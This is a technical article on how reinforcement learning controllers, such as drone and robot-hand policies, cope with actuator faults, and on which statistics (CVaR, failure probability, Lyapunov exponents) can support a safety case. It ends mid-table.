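# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to execution failures, and the stability evidence a safety case needs

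## What the agent chooses and what actually happens

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment, $s_t$, and chooses an action, $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the current situation. The method suits problems where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example.

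Standard training assumes that the environment carries out the action the agent chose. In practice, a motor may deliver half its thrust, or a command may arrive late or never. An execution failure occurs when the action carried out differs from the action chosen. An agent is robust to such failures if it works acceptably despite them.

In *RL-STPA*, which describes a method of hazard analysis for learned controllers, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fly a small four-rotor drone through a forest. It had to deliver a package within 0.5 m of a target and stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. For a drone like this, the state might be its position, speed and tilt, and its distance to the nearest trees. The action is the thrust of each rotor. The reward could be 100 for a gentle touchdown, minus 100 for a crash and minus 1 for every step in the air.

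The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, with later rewards counting for less: each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the touchdown reward of 100 is worth about 37 when it lies 100 steps ahead. Two flights under the same policy can earn different returns, because the wind or the starting point differs, so training aims at the expected return, the average over many runs:

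$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over runs in which the agent follows $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest such average. The usual setting for this formula is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, the discount factor and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

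The policy and the drone form a closed loop, since each responds to the other. Suppose the drone is descending at 2 m/s and the policy commands enough thrust to slow the descent by 0.5 m/s in the next step, but the rotors deliver only half of that braking. The drone is now descending at 1.75 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s and is lower than it should be, and the policy must choose its next action from this state. If it brakes harder, the error shrinks. If the rotors are already at full thrust, or if the drone has entered a state that hardly ever occurred in training, the next action may be worse than the last and increase the error. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph it gets next. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, add that a policy without information about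 the fault treats the unexpected states as normal outcomes and keeps choosing actions based on them.

### Kinds of execution failure

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, places a "disruptor" between the agent and the environment. The policy produces an action $a_t$, the disruptor turns it into the executed action $\tilde{a}_t$, and the environment responds only to $\tilde{a}_t$. In this setup, the common execution failures differ only in what the disruptor does.

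| Failure | Formula | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | $\tilde{a}_t = a_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t$ random | Vibration makes a rotor's thrust waver around the commanded value |
| Constant bias | $\tilde{a}_t = a_t + b$ | A badly calibrated joint sits a few degrees away from its command |
| Replaced action | $\tilde{a}_t = \phi(a_t)$ with probability $p$, otherwise $a_t$ | A flipped bit in the radio link turns "left" into "right" |
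| Dropped command, previous one repeated | $\tilde{a}_t = m_t a_t + (1-m_t)\,\tilde{a}_{t-1}$, where $m_t$ is 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1 | A message is lost and the motor keeps its last setting |
| Delay | $\tilde{a}_t = a_{t-\delta}$ | A slow onboard computer issues each command several steps late |
| Weakened actuator | $\tilde{a}_t = g\,a_t$, with $0 \le g < 1$ | A chipped propeller gives 70 per cent of the commanded thrust |
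| Stuck actuator | $\tilde{a}_t = c$ from step $t_0$ onwards | A seized joint stays where it was when the fault began |
| Single push | $s_{t+1} = s'_{t+1} + w$ at one step only | A gust knocks the drone sideways |

In the last row, $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the drone would have reached without the gust. The push belongs in the list because the error it leaves in the state enters the closed loop in exactly the same way as the error from an execution failure. Strictly speaking, a push is not an execution failure, because the rotors do what the policy commanded. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, accordingly classes pushes and wind as changes in the dynamics of the environment.

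Several of the other formulas come from *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a robot hand with 16 motorised joints. Its experiments apply the faults to the joint position that the controller requests, so a weakened joint covers only a fraction of each requested movement. *RobustVLA* (2025) studies robots that act from camera images and written instructions. It uses random noise to represent vibration and irregular actuator response, and constant bias to represent wear and calibration drift.

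Delay differs from most of the other failures in a way that has practical consequences. Take an action that a fault replaces with probability $p$. Averaging over the two cases gives a new transition function,

$$P_f(s' \mid s, a) = (1-p)\,P(s' \mid s, a) + p\,P(s' \mid s, \phi(a)),$$

and the result is still a Markov decision process with the same states. Under a delay of $\delta$ steps the next state depends on $a_{t-\delta}$, which is not part of $s_t$. The Markov property fails until someone enlarges the state to include the queue of commands still on their way. Repeated commands cause the same trouble, since the last executed action matters too. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains against actions that come out too strong or too weak, and it names delay and saturation (a command beyond what the actuator can deliver)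 as cases that its method cannot handle without reformulation.

Delay on its own can also look harmless in a fully deterministic simulator, because an agent with access to its queued commands can work out the state in which a new command will take effect and plan as if there were no delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) therefore adds noise to the actions, with a noise factor of 5 per cent of the action range, and concludes that fair tests of delay need some randomness in the dynamics.

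The damage a failure does depends heavily on the task and on the part affected. In tests by Chen and colleagues, delay cut a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late action during balancing ends in a fall. In the hand experiments of Deng and colleagues, a policy trained without faults kept a cube rotating in 97.46 per cent of healthy simulated runs and in 87.73 per cent of runs with a mixture of faults. The average drop was about ten points, but a constant bias on the index finger lowered the rate by 51.80 points, while several other pairings of fault and finger lowered it far less. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) compares, in simulation, several ways of redistributing commands among a drone's motors after one weakens, and finds that the best choice depends on which motor it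 is.

### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault, such as one lost message, passes by itself. A persistent fault lasts until somebody repairs it or the task ends. An intermittent fault comes and goes. Natan and colleagues give the example of a component that fails periodically from overheating. Their benchmark represents this range with one parameter, the probability that the fault acts at each step, and a probability of 1 makes the fault persistent. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) reports that during training, transient faults can cause a sudden drop in reward, whereas permanent faults can keep it low throughout.

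When a fault starts deserves as much attention as how long it lasts. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trains its robust comparison policy with a fault, such as a weakened or delayed actuator, that is sampled at the start of a run and kept to the end. Deng and colleagues start each run without a fault and introduce it later. Only the second method tests the change itself, when the hand is already holding the object and its grip suddenly stops working as before.

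An agent often has no direct sign that its action failed, because its input contains the state, and perhaps its own past choices, but not the executed action $\tilde{a}_t$. *CAPABLE* (2026) formalizes this for robot arms. A persistent fault $f$ replaces the normal transition function with a faulty one, and the policy, which does not observe $f$, must infer the fault's effects from the execution history. If the drone sinks faster than expected, the cause could be a weak rotor, a downdraught or a heavy package, and a single observation is not enough to tell which.

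Several observations can help if they include the right quantities. Deng and colleagues gave their fault-adapting policy a memory and a running measure of the gap between commanded and measured joint positions and of how that gap was changing. Removing these command-response signals lowered its success rate under faults by 2.12 percentage points. This is modest evidence that the signals are useful, and software imposed the faults on the commands, so the test did not include broken motors or gears.

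### Problems that resemble execution failure

Sensor noise corrupts the policy's input. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), distinguishes sensor errors from actuator errors by where they enter. With a faulty sensor, the agent chooses $a = \pi(\tilde{s})$ from a wrong state $\tilde{s}$, and the environment executes $a$ as chosen. With a faulty actuator, the agent chooses from the correct state, but the environment executes a different action. A drone whose altimeter reads a metre too high will brake too late even if all four rotors work perfectly. The two problems can also occur together. Losing a rotor can make a drone spin and vibrate, and the quadrotor in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) has four anti-torque plates to keep its laser scanner usable during the spin.

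Training instability is distinct from execution failure. It means that a policy's performance swings or collapses while its weights are still changing, or varies widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. An execution failure can make a policy fail even if its weights have not changed for months. Software errors during training can also change the policy without any visible instability. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes faults in the data that pass from the environment to the training program. In 888 of 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of a fault-free run with the same seed. Some of the resulting policies scored far below normal, although their learning curves had passed both of the paper's checks. These faults change the policy that training produces, but they do not interfere with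 the execution of its choices.

A badly chosen reward can cause harm even when every component works. If the reward counts only the time to touchdown, a drone may learn to hit the ground hard while its rotors deliver exactly the thrust that the policy commanded. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that the reward function implicitly defines all of the agent's objectives, including safety. Robustness to execution failures would not fix a badly chosen reward, since it would only make the agent pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

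### The fault model and the safety case

A fault model specifies which execution failures an analysis considers, how large they are and how often they occur. Deng and colleagues describe each fault by the affected joints, its type, its severity and the step at which it begins. In training, half of the runs contain a fault, which affects only one joint. A dropout fault loses between 50 and 80 per cent of the commands, and a delay lasts 12 to 24 control steps, or 0.4 to 0.8 seconds at their control rate. The model does not cover mechanical breakages or faults in two joints at once.

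A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It needs an explicit fault model because a claim such as "the drone lands safely" is unclear unless the reader knows which failures it covers. Senczyszyn and colleagues specify actuator lags of up to five time steps and winds of up to 40 mph in their drone analysis. Good results within those limits would support a claim about lag and wind, but not about how safely the drone flies with a stuck rotor.

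### Diagnosing a failed action

If something goes wrong, operators will want to know which action failed and how. Natan and colleagues formalize this problem. The diagnosing program receives the policy $\pi$, a simulator $\chi$ of the environment's normal behaviour, and a record of observed states. A consistency function rates, from 0 to 1, how likely normal execution is to have produced the record. If the rating is at or below a chosen threshold, there is a fault to explain.

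The conclusions the program can draw depend on the information it has about faults. A weak fault model describes only normal behaviour, so the program can do no more than label an action abnormal. That may be enough for an operator who just needs to replace a part quickly. A strong fault model describes the possible faults exactly. In the paper's benchmark, each fault is a function, like $\phi$ in the table above, that takes the policy's action and returns the action executed. The program can then try each candidate fault in the simulator and keep those that reproduce the record.

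Diagnosis is easiest when the policy and environment are deterministic and the record is complete. The program can then compute the chosen action and the state that should follow, so any mismatch identifies the failed action. *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions*, by Natan, Stern and Kalech, earlier addressed persistent faults under these deterministic assumptions. Relaxing any of these conditions makes diagnosis harder. In a random environment, an unexpected outcome may be due to chance, and with a random policy, the program may not be able to tell which action the agent chose. If states are missing from the record, several explanations remain possible. An intermittent fault may be active or inactive at each step, so a run of $n$ steps has up to $2^n$ fault histories. The fault may also leave no trace if it happens to return the action the policy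 chose.

The 2026 paper defines the problem and supplies test data, but it does not report how well any diagnosis method performs. The data come from seven standard environments, including balancing a pole on a cart and the video game Pong, with runs of up to 200 steps. All seven have a small set of discrete actions, so the data include no faults that weaken a continuous action such as thrust. Each fault depends only on the current action, so the data also omit delays and repeated commands, which are among the failures that matter most for physical machines. Natan and colleagues propose that later work learn the fault functions from data and not require a given policy and simulator.

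Relying on a correct simulator is a weakness, because a mismatch between prediction and record could come from the simulator rather than the agent. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) examines simulator faults such as a missing term in the equations of motion or a cruder method of numerical integration. It also shows that a program that always reports the best-fitting fault will report one even when the system is healthy, since each candidate fits well when its parameter takes the normal value. A usable diagnosis method therefore needs "no fault" and "none of the listed faults" among its possible answers.

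## Why a high average return can hide failures

Evaluations of a policy usually report only its average return, but very different distributions of returns can have the same average. Suppose policy A flies a delivery drone perfectly in 85 per cent of runs, scoring 100, and crashes in the other 15 per cent, scoring 0. Policy B flies more cautiously and scores 85 every time, so it has the same average as A but never crashes. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs the rest of the time.

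| Summary of the returns | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
| Median | 100 | 85 |
| Standard deviation | 35.7 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent of runs (CVaR) | 0 | 85 |
| Probability of failure (a crash) | 0.15 | 0 |

The standard deviation of A is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 15^2 + 0.15 \times 85^2} \approx 35.7$. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the runs from their median. A's median is 100 and 85 per cent of its runs score exactly that, so its MAD is 0. The interquartile range (IQR) is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Both are 100, so the IQR is also 0.

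Statisticians call the MAD and the IQR robust because a few extreme values hardly change them. This is useful if the extreme values are measurement errors, but A's extreme values are its crashes. A's IQR would stay at 0 until about a quarter of its runs crashed, and its MAD would stay at 0 until about half did.

Crashes increase the standard deviation, but unusually high scores increase it just as much. Suppose fast deliveries earn a bonus, and policy C never crashes, scoring 70 in 85 per cent of runs and 170 in the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are the same as A's.

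### Policy reproducibility and the lower confidence bound

Flageat and colleagues define policy reproducibility as the ability of a policy to obtain similar performance when it runs many times. They measure it by the spread of the returns, and they combine spread and performance in a lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the policy's performance, $\sigma_\pi$ is its spread, and the user chooses the weight $\alpha \ge 0$. The main experiments use the mean return for $P_\pi$ and the MAD for $\sigma_\pi$. At $\alpha = 0$ the bound equals the mean.

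The experiments trained policies for two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with 10 random seeds per algorithm. Each final policy then ran 256 times. Separate experiments added noise to the actions, the observations, the rewards or the network's weights, and the noise had the same distribution in training and evaluation. SAC and TD3 are widely used algorithms that learn from the reward at each step. Evolution strategies (ES) instead perturb the network's weights and move towards perturbations with a higher total reward. Flageat and colleagues also built a variant, R-ES, that penalises the standard deviation across repeated runs. The results for Ant include these:

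| Noise on | Measure | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | MAD | 119.22 | 107.94 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| | Mean return | 6,752 | 5,003 | 4,349 | 4,790 |
| Observations | MAD | 56.34 | 143.77 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| | Mean return | −184 | 158 | 4,594 | 4,644 |
| Network weights | MAD | 1.74 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Mean return | −537 | −429 | −18 | 6 |

Under action noise, the low-spread policies had lower returns. R-ES's mean return was 29 per cent below SAC's, though only 4 per cent below TD3's. Under observation noise there was no such trade-off, because both evolution strategies had less spread and far higher returns. When noise was added to the weights, R-ES consistently achieved almost nothing, so its MAD of 0.00 was not a sign of useful reproducibility.

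The advantage of evolution strategies was also much weaker on HalfCheetah. Under action noise, R-ES had a MAD of 134.01, TD3 139.37 and plain ES 182.33. With noise on the weights, SAC had the lowest spread. Spread therefore depended on the robot and the kind of noise as well as the algorithm.

An appendix repeats the comparison using the standard deviation. Its scores for Ant under action noise imply standard deviations of roughly 1,600 for SAC, 180 for ES and 60 for R-ES. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over seeds. Half of a typical ES policy's runs were within about one point of the median, so some runs must have been very far from it to produce a standard deviation of 180. The standard deviation ranks SAC and ES in the same order as the MAD does, but the MAD makes both look far steadier than they were.

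When the lower confidence bound uses the mean and the MAD, drone policies A and B both score 85 whatever the value of $\alpha$. Replacing the mean with the median, as Flageat and colleagues recommend when there are few evaluation runs, raises A's score to 100 and leaves B's at 85, so the bound favours the policy that crashes. With the mean and the standard deviation, A scores $85 - 35.7\alpha$, so B ranks higher for any positive $\alpha$. However, this bound also penalises the harmless policy C as heavily as A.

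### Measuring the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst given fraction of runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, included it in their set of reliability measures because the IQR "cuts off the tails" of a distribution. For a return $G$ and a fraction $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F_G^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

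where $F_G^{-1}(u)$ is the return at the $u$-th quantile, so $F_G^{-1}(0.05)$ is the 5th percentile. For policy A, every run in the worst 5 per cent is a crash, and the result is 0. The worst 20 per cent consists of the 15 per cent that crash and another 5 per cent that score 100, which gives $(0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 100)/0.20 = 25$.

The integral matters when many runs have the same score. Chan and colleagues use a simpler definition, the mean of all runs at or below the quantile. A's 20th percentile is 100 and no run scores higher, so their definition includes every run and gives 85, the ordinary mean.

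CVaR measures how bad the worst runs are, and it may not reveal how common failure is. A's worst-5-per-cent CVaR would be 0 whether it crashed in 5 per cent of runs or in 50 per cent. Very rare failures cause a different problem. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that if fewer than a fraction $\beta$ of runs fall short of the maximum return $x^\star$, then

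$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G] - (1-\beta)\,x^\star}{\beta}.$$

In this case, CVaR contains no information beyond the mean. For example, a drone that scores 0 in 2 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest has a mean of 98 and a worst-5-per-cent CVaR of 60. So does a drone that scores 50 in 4 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest, although the first crashes in its bad runs and the second might only deliver late. Lowering $\beta$ to 2 per cent would separate them, giving CVaRs of 0 and 50.

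### Tail costs in trained policies

A return often mixes safety with speed and other goals, so some researchers measure safety separately. They give each unsafe step a cost, add up the costs over a run and set a budget for the total. CVaR here is the average cost of the runs with the highest costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but the average cost of its worst tenth is four times the budget.

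They found such gaps in simulated robots trained with standard safe-learning methods. On one navigation task, the CPO method had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139. On an object-pushing task, another method had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204. Many of the other navigation policies exceeded the budget even on average, so the mean alone revealed a problem. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that accounts for tail risk, gives a better idea of how often the mean is misleading. Of 175 trained policies, 18 met the budget on average but had a CVaR above it, and most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

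A high average return can also stay the same while safety gets worse. When Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with one, four and eight hazards in the arena, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and then 176.9. The comparison used a single training seed, and the result for two hazards broke the pattern. Learned landing controllers can likewise earn high rewards while touching down unsafely.

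Rare execution failures are even harder to see in the average, because most flights are healthy. Suppose a drone scores 95 when its rotors work and 10 when one is weak, and a rotor is weak on one flight in a hundred. The mean is 94.15, less than a point below the healthy score. Even the mean of the worst 5 per cent of flights (the CVaR) is 78, since four-fifths of those flights are healthy. The failure becomes obvious only when testers evaluate the weak-rotor flights separately.

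### How many runs a tail estimate takes

The usual estimate of CVaR sorts the runs and averages the worst ones. From 100 runs, the worst-10-per-cent estimate uses ten of them and the worst-5-per-cent estimate only five. An equivalent formula shows what this does to accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G) = q_\beta - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(q_\beta - G,\,0)]}{\beta},$$

where $q_\beta$ is the $\beta$-quantile. The expectation is the average shortfall below that quantile. Dividing by $\beta$ multiplies any sampling error in the shortfall by 20 when $\beta$ is 5 per cent.

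Bourigault and colleagues illustrate the formula with returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, which occur with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88. The 10 per cent quantile is 0.5 and the average shortfall below it is $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, so the CVaR is $0.5 - 0.02/0.1 = 0.3$. In this example, estimating the CVaR takes about 18 times as many runs as estimating the mean to the same precision. The shortfall has a variance of 0.0096, which becomes 0.96 when divided by $\beta^2 = 0.01$, while the return has a variance of 0.0536. A standard error of 0.05 therefore takes roughly 380 runs for the CVaR and a little over 20 for the mean.

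*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) shows that estimating conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) with an error of at most $\epsilon$ takes a number of runs proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. This bound assumes that extreme outcomes become rare quickly enough. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) extends the guarantees to distributions with heavier tails, using an estimator that truncates extreme values.

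If a simulator can restart from any state, testers can avoid spending most of their budget on uneventful runs. The method of Bourigault and colleagues first samples every combination of state and action a few times. It then estimates how strongly uncertainty about each combination affects the CVaR, and samples the influential ones more. On small benchmark problems, it matched the accuracy of complete runs with a quarter to half as many samples. But the first round can miss a rare, serious outcome, and the method then takes too few samples from the state that matters most. In a test where all combinations were equally influential, its squared error was 4.3 to 5.4 times that of even sampling.

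### Which summaries can support a safety claim

A claim that a policy is safe under a given fault needs an estimate of the failure probability in runs with that fault. The definition of failure should not depend on the return; it could be, for example, coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, measures how severe those runs are, which a count of failures leaves out. Both estimates should include their uncertainty and the number of runs used, because a CVaR from five bad runs is weak evidence.

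The mean return is still useful for checking that the agent does its job, since a drone that never takes off avoids collisions but doesn't complete its task. Testers can treat a high standard deviation as a reason to look at individual runs. A low MAD or IQR cannot support a safety claim, because both can be zero for a policy that crashes in 15 per cent of its flights.

All these summaries also reduce each run to a single number, so they do not show whether an error grew or died out, or how close a successful run came to failing.

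### Differences between training runs

The distributions so far describe repeated runs of one trained policy. Training again with the same algorithm may produce a policy that behaves differently. *GzDRL* (2026), a software framework for training simulated robots, illustrates this with a drone that learns to hover. Five training runs with the same random seed produced identical policies. With different seeds, the standard deviation of the final return was 7.05 per cent of the mean.

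Averages can mislead at this level too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm whose trained agents have an average return of about −425, although most score about −450 and a few score −250. Researchers often compare algorithms by the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom 25 per cent of runs before averaging (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). This makes comparisons less sensitive to unusual seeds, but it also means an algorithm could produce a useless policy in one training run out of five without affecting its score. The results of Flageat and colleagues above are interquartile means over ten seeds, so they have the same limitation.

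Even two policies with equal returns can act differently and fail in different situations. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference directly. They take pairs of policies from independent training runs of an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and compare the probabilities that the two assign to actions in the same state:

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)},\,\pi^{(j)}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi^{(j)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

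The states $s$ are those that the trained policies visit, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A lower $\mathcal{V}$ means more consistent behaviour. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires two training runs with the same internal random seed but different experience to produce identical policies with high probability.

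The QED method builds on algorithms that reward a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. In the idealised form, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/T)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future return and the temperature $T$ sets the amount of randomness. If two training runs have estimates that differ by at most $d$ in a state, the divergence between their policies there is at most $2d/T$. Raising the temperature where estimates disagree therefore keeps the policies close. Estimates from other runs aren't available during a single training run, so QED instead uses the disagreement between two estimators trained side by side.

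Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each and found that it reduced the divergence between policies by a factor of about 100, with little loss of return at well-chosen settings. In a running task, three conventionally trained policies started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while those trained with QED all started with a wide jump. The distance between the policies' actions also fell, which matters because more randomness can lower the divergence by itself, since wide distributions overlap.

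More consistent behaviour did not always mean more consistent returns. With one base algorithm, MAD-SAC, the variation in return between training runs fell by up to 50 per cent. With SAC it did not fall, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn. The strictest settings also slowed learning and reduced the return by about 5 per cent for MAD-SAC and more than 10 per cent for SAC.

Consistency between training runs would help a safety case because test results for one policy would be better evidence about the next version. Consistency alone is not evidence of safety, since every run could produce the same dangerous behaviour. QED does not yet make policies similar enough to rely on earlier test results, particularly on tasks with many joints to control, so a retrained policy needs its own tests.

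## How a small disturbance grows under a trained policy

A failed action leaves a drone slightly lower, faster or more tilted than it would otherwise be, and the closed loop of policy and drone then either shrinks that error or enlarges it. To measure this, take two copies of the same flight whose starting states differ by a tiny gap $\delta_0$. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the gap after $t$ steps is roughly

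$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap grows by about 10.5% per step, and at $\lambda = -0.1$ it shrinks by about 9.5% per step.

The growth rate depends on the direction of the error, so a state with $N$ components has $N$ exponents, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$. The largest one dominates in the long run, because almost every error has some part in the fastest-growing direction. This maximal Lyapunov exponent has the formal definition

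$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

The inner limit restricts the measure to very small errors, so a policy with a negative exponent can still crash after a hard enough push.

The sum of the exponents gives the growth rate of the volume of a small cloud of starting states. Suppose a system with two state components has exponents of 0.1 and −0.3. After ten steps, a small circle of starting states has become an ellipse 2.7 times as long and a twentieth as wide. Neighbouring runs have moved apart, even though the area has fallen to about 14 per cent of its original value. If the runs also stay within a limited region, the cloud has to fold back on itself, and this repeated stretching and folding produces chaos.

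Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify closed loops by the signs of these two quantities:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Behaviour of two nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | They converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | They separate exponentially but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | They separate exponentially |

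They also count a maximal exponent of zero as stable, although a small error then merely persists. A positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents don't prove chaos either. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that a system with an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. An uncontrolled pole with some friction, standing exactly upright, has a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum, but after a nudge it falls over and ends up hanging still.

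### Estimating the exponents

Young and Pugeault estimate the exponents with a method that dates from 1980:

1. Pick a starting state and run the policy from it. This is the reference run.
2. For each state component, make a copy of the starting state and shift that component by 0.0001.
3. Run the reference and all the copies for 10 steps, then compute the difference between each copy and the reference.
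4. Make the differences perpendicular to one another. The first keeps its direction, the second loses whatever part of it lies along the first, and so on.
5. Record the logarithm of how much each difference has grown, and rescale it to 0.0001.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the run has lasted 1,000 steps. The sum of the logarithms for each direction, divided by 1,000, is the estimate of its exponent.

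If a difference grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in one ten-step round, that round contributes $\ln(5)/10 \approx 0.16$ per step.

Rescaling is needed because the gap between the runs would otherwise soon reach the largest size the task allows and stop growing. Step 4 prevents all the differences from turning towards the fastest-growing direction, which would make the method find only the maximal exponent. Young and Pugeault chose a perturbation large enough to avoid rounding errors and averaged the results over 20 starting states. Their estimates had settled by the number of states and steps they used.

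### Chaos in trained controllers

Young and Pugeault trained policies on seven simulated tasks, three per task with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and improves its policy using the model's predictions. The state has four components in Pointmass, Cartpole Balance and Cartpole Swingup. It has 18 in Walker Stand, Walker Walk and Walker Run, which use a two-legged robot, and in Cheetah Run, which uses a running robot. All three algorithms earned far higher returns than a controller that did nothing.

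That passive controller had a maximal exponent of zero on every task, so any growth or decay of errors came from the learned policies. SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks, which reward the agent for holding the system in one place. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks, and its runs kept circling within a high-reward region without settling. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos.

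In one example, Young and Pugeault ran a policy trained with SAC on the walker from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, which they changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs separated markedly after about 50 steps and ended with significantly different total rewards.

The exponent for Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk was 0.1614. An error of 0.0001 then reaches size 1 after

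$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.0001)}{0.1614} = \frac{9.21}{0.1614} \approx 57 \text{ steps}.$$

The estimate of 57 steps treats the exponent as a rate per step, which its definition implies and the torso example is consistent with. If the rate were per ten-step round, the separation would take about 570 steps. The estimate is rough because exponential growth slows once the gap is large, and because "size 1" combines metres, radians and speeds. For a single joint angle, size 1 would be one radian, or about 57 degrees.

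*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) measures how far ahead prediction is possible by the Lyapunov time, which is the reciprocal of the exponent. For this walker it is 6.2 steps, in which an error grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. Better sensors extend the range of prediction very little, since measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds $\ln(10)/0.1614 \approx 14$ steps, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only 43.

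### Penalising divergence in training

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the chaos by changing Dreamer V3's training. Its learned model is random, so predicting several times from the same state gives several possible futures. Their regulariser, an extra penalty in the training objective, makes three such predictions and adds their spread to the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big]$$

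Here $S_t$ is the set of predicted states at step $t$, $H_t$ is the set of the model's internal states, and $T$ is a short horizon. The penalty is a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, and it depends on the model's accuracy.

The table gives their results. The last two columns follow from the exponents by the calculation above.

| Task | Return: standard | Return: regularised | Exponent: standard | Exponent: regularised | Steps from 0.0001 to 1: standard | Steps from 0.0001 to 1: regularised |
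|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 283 | never |
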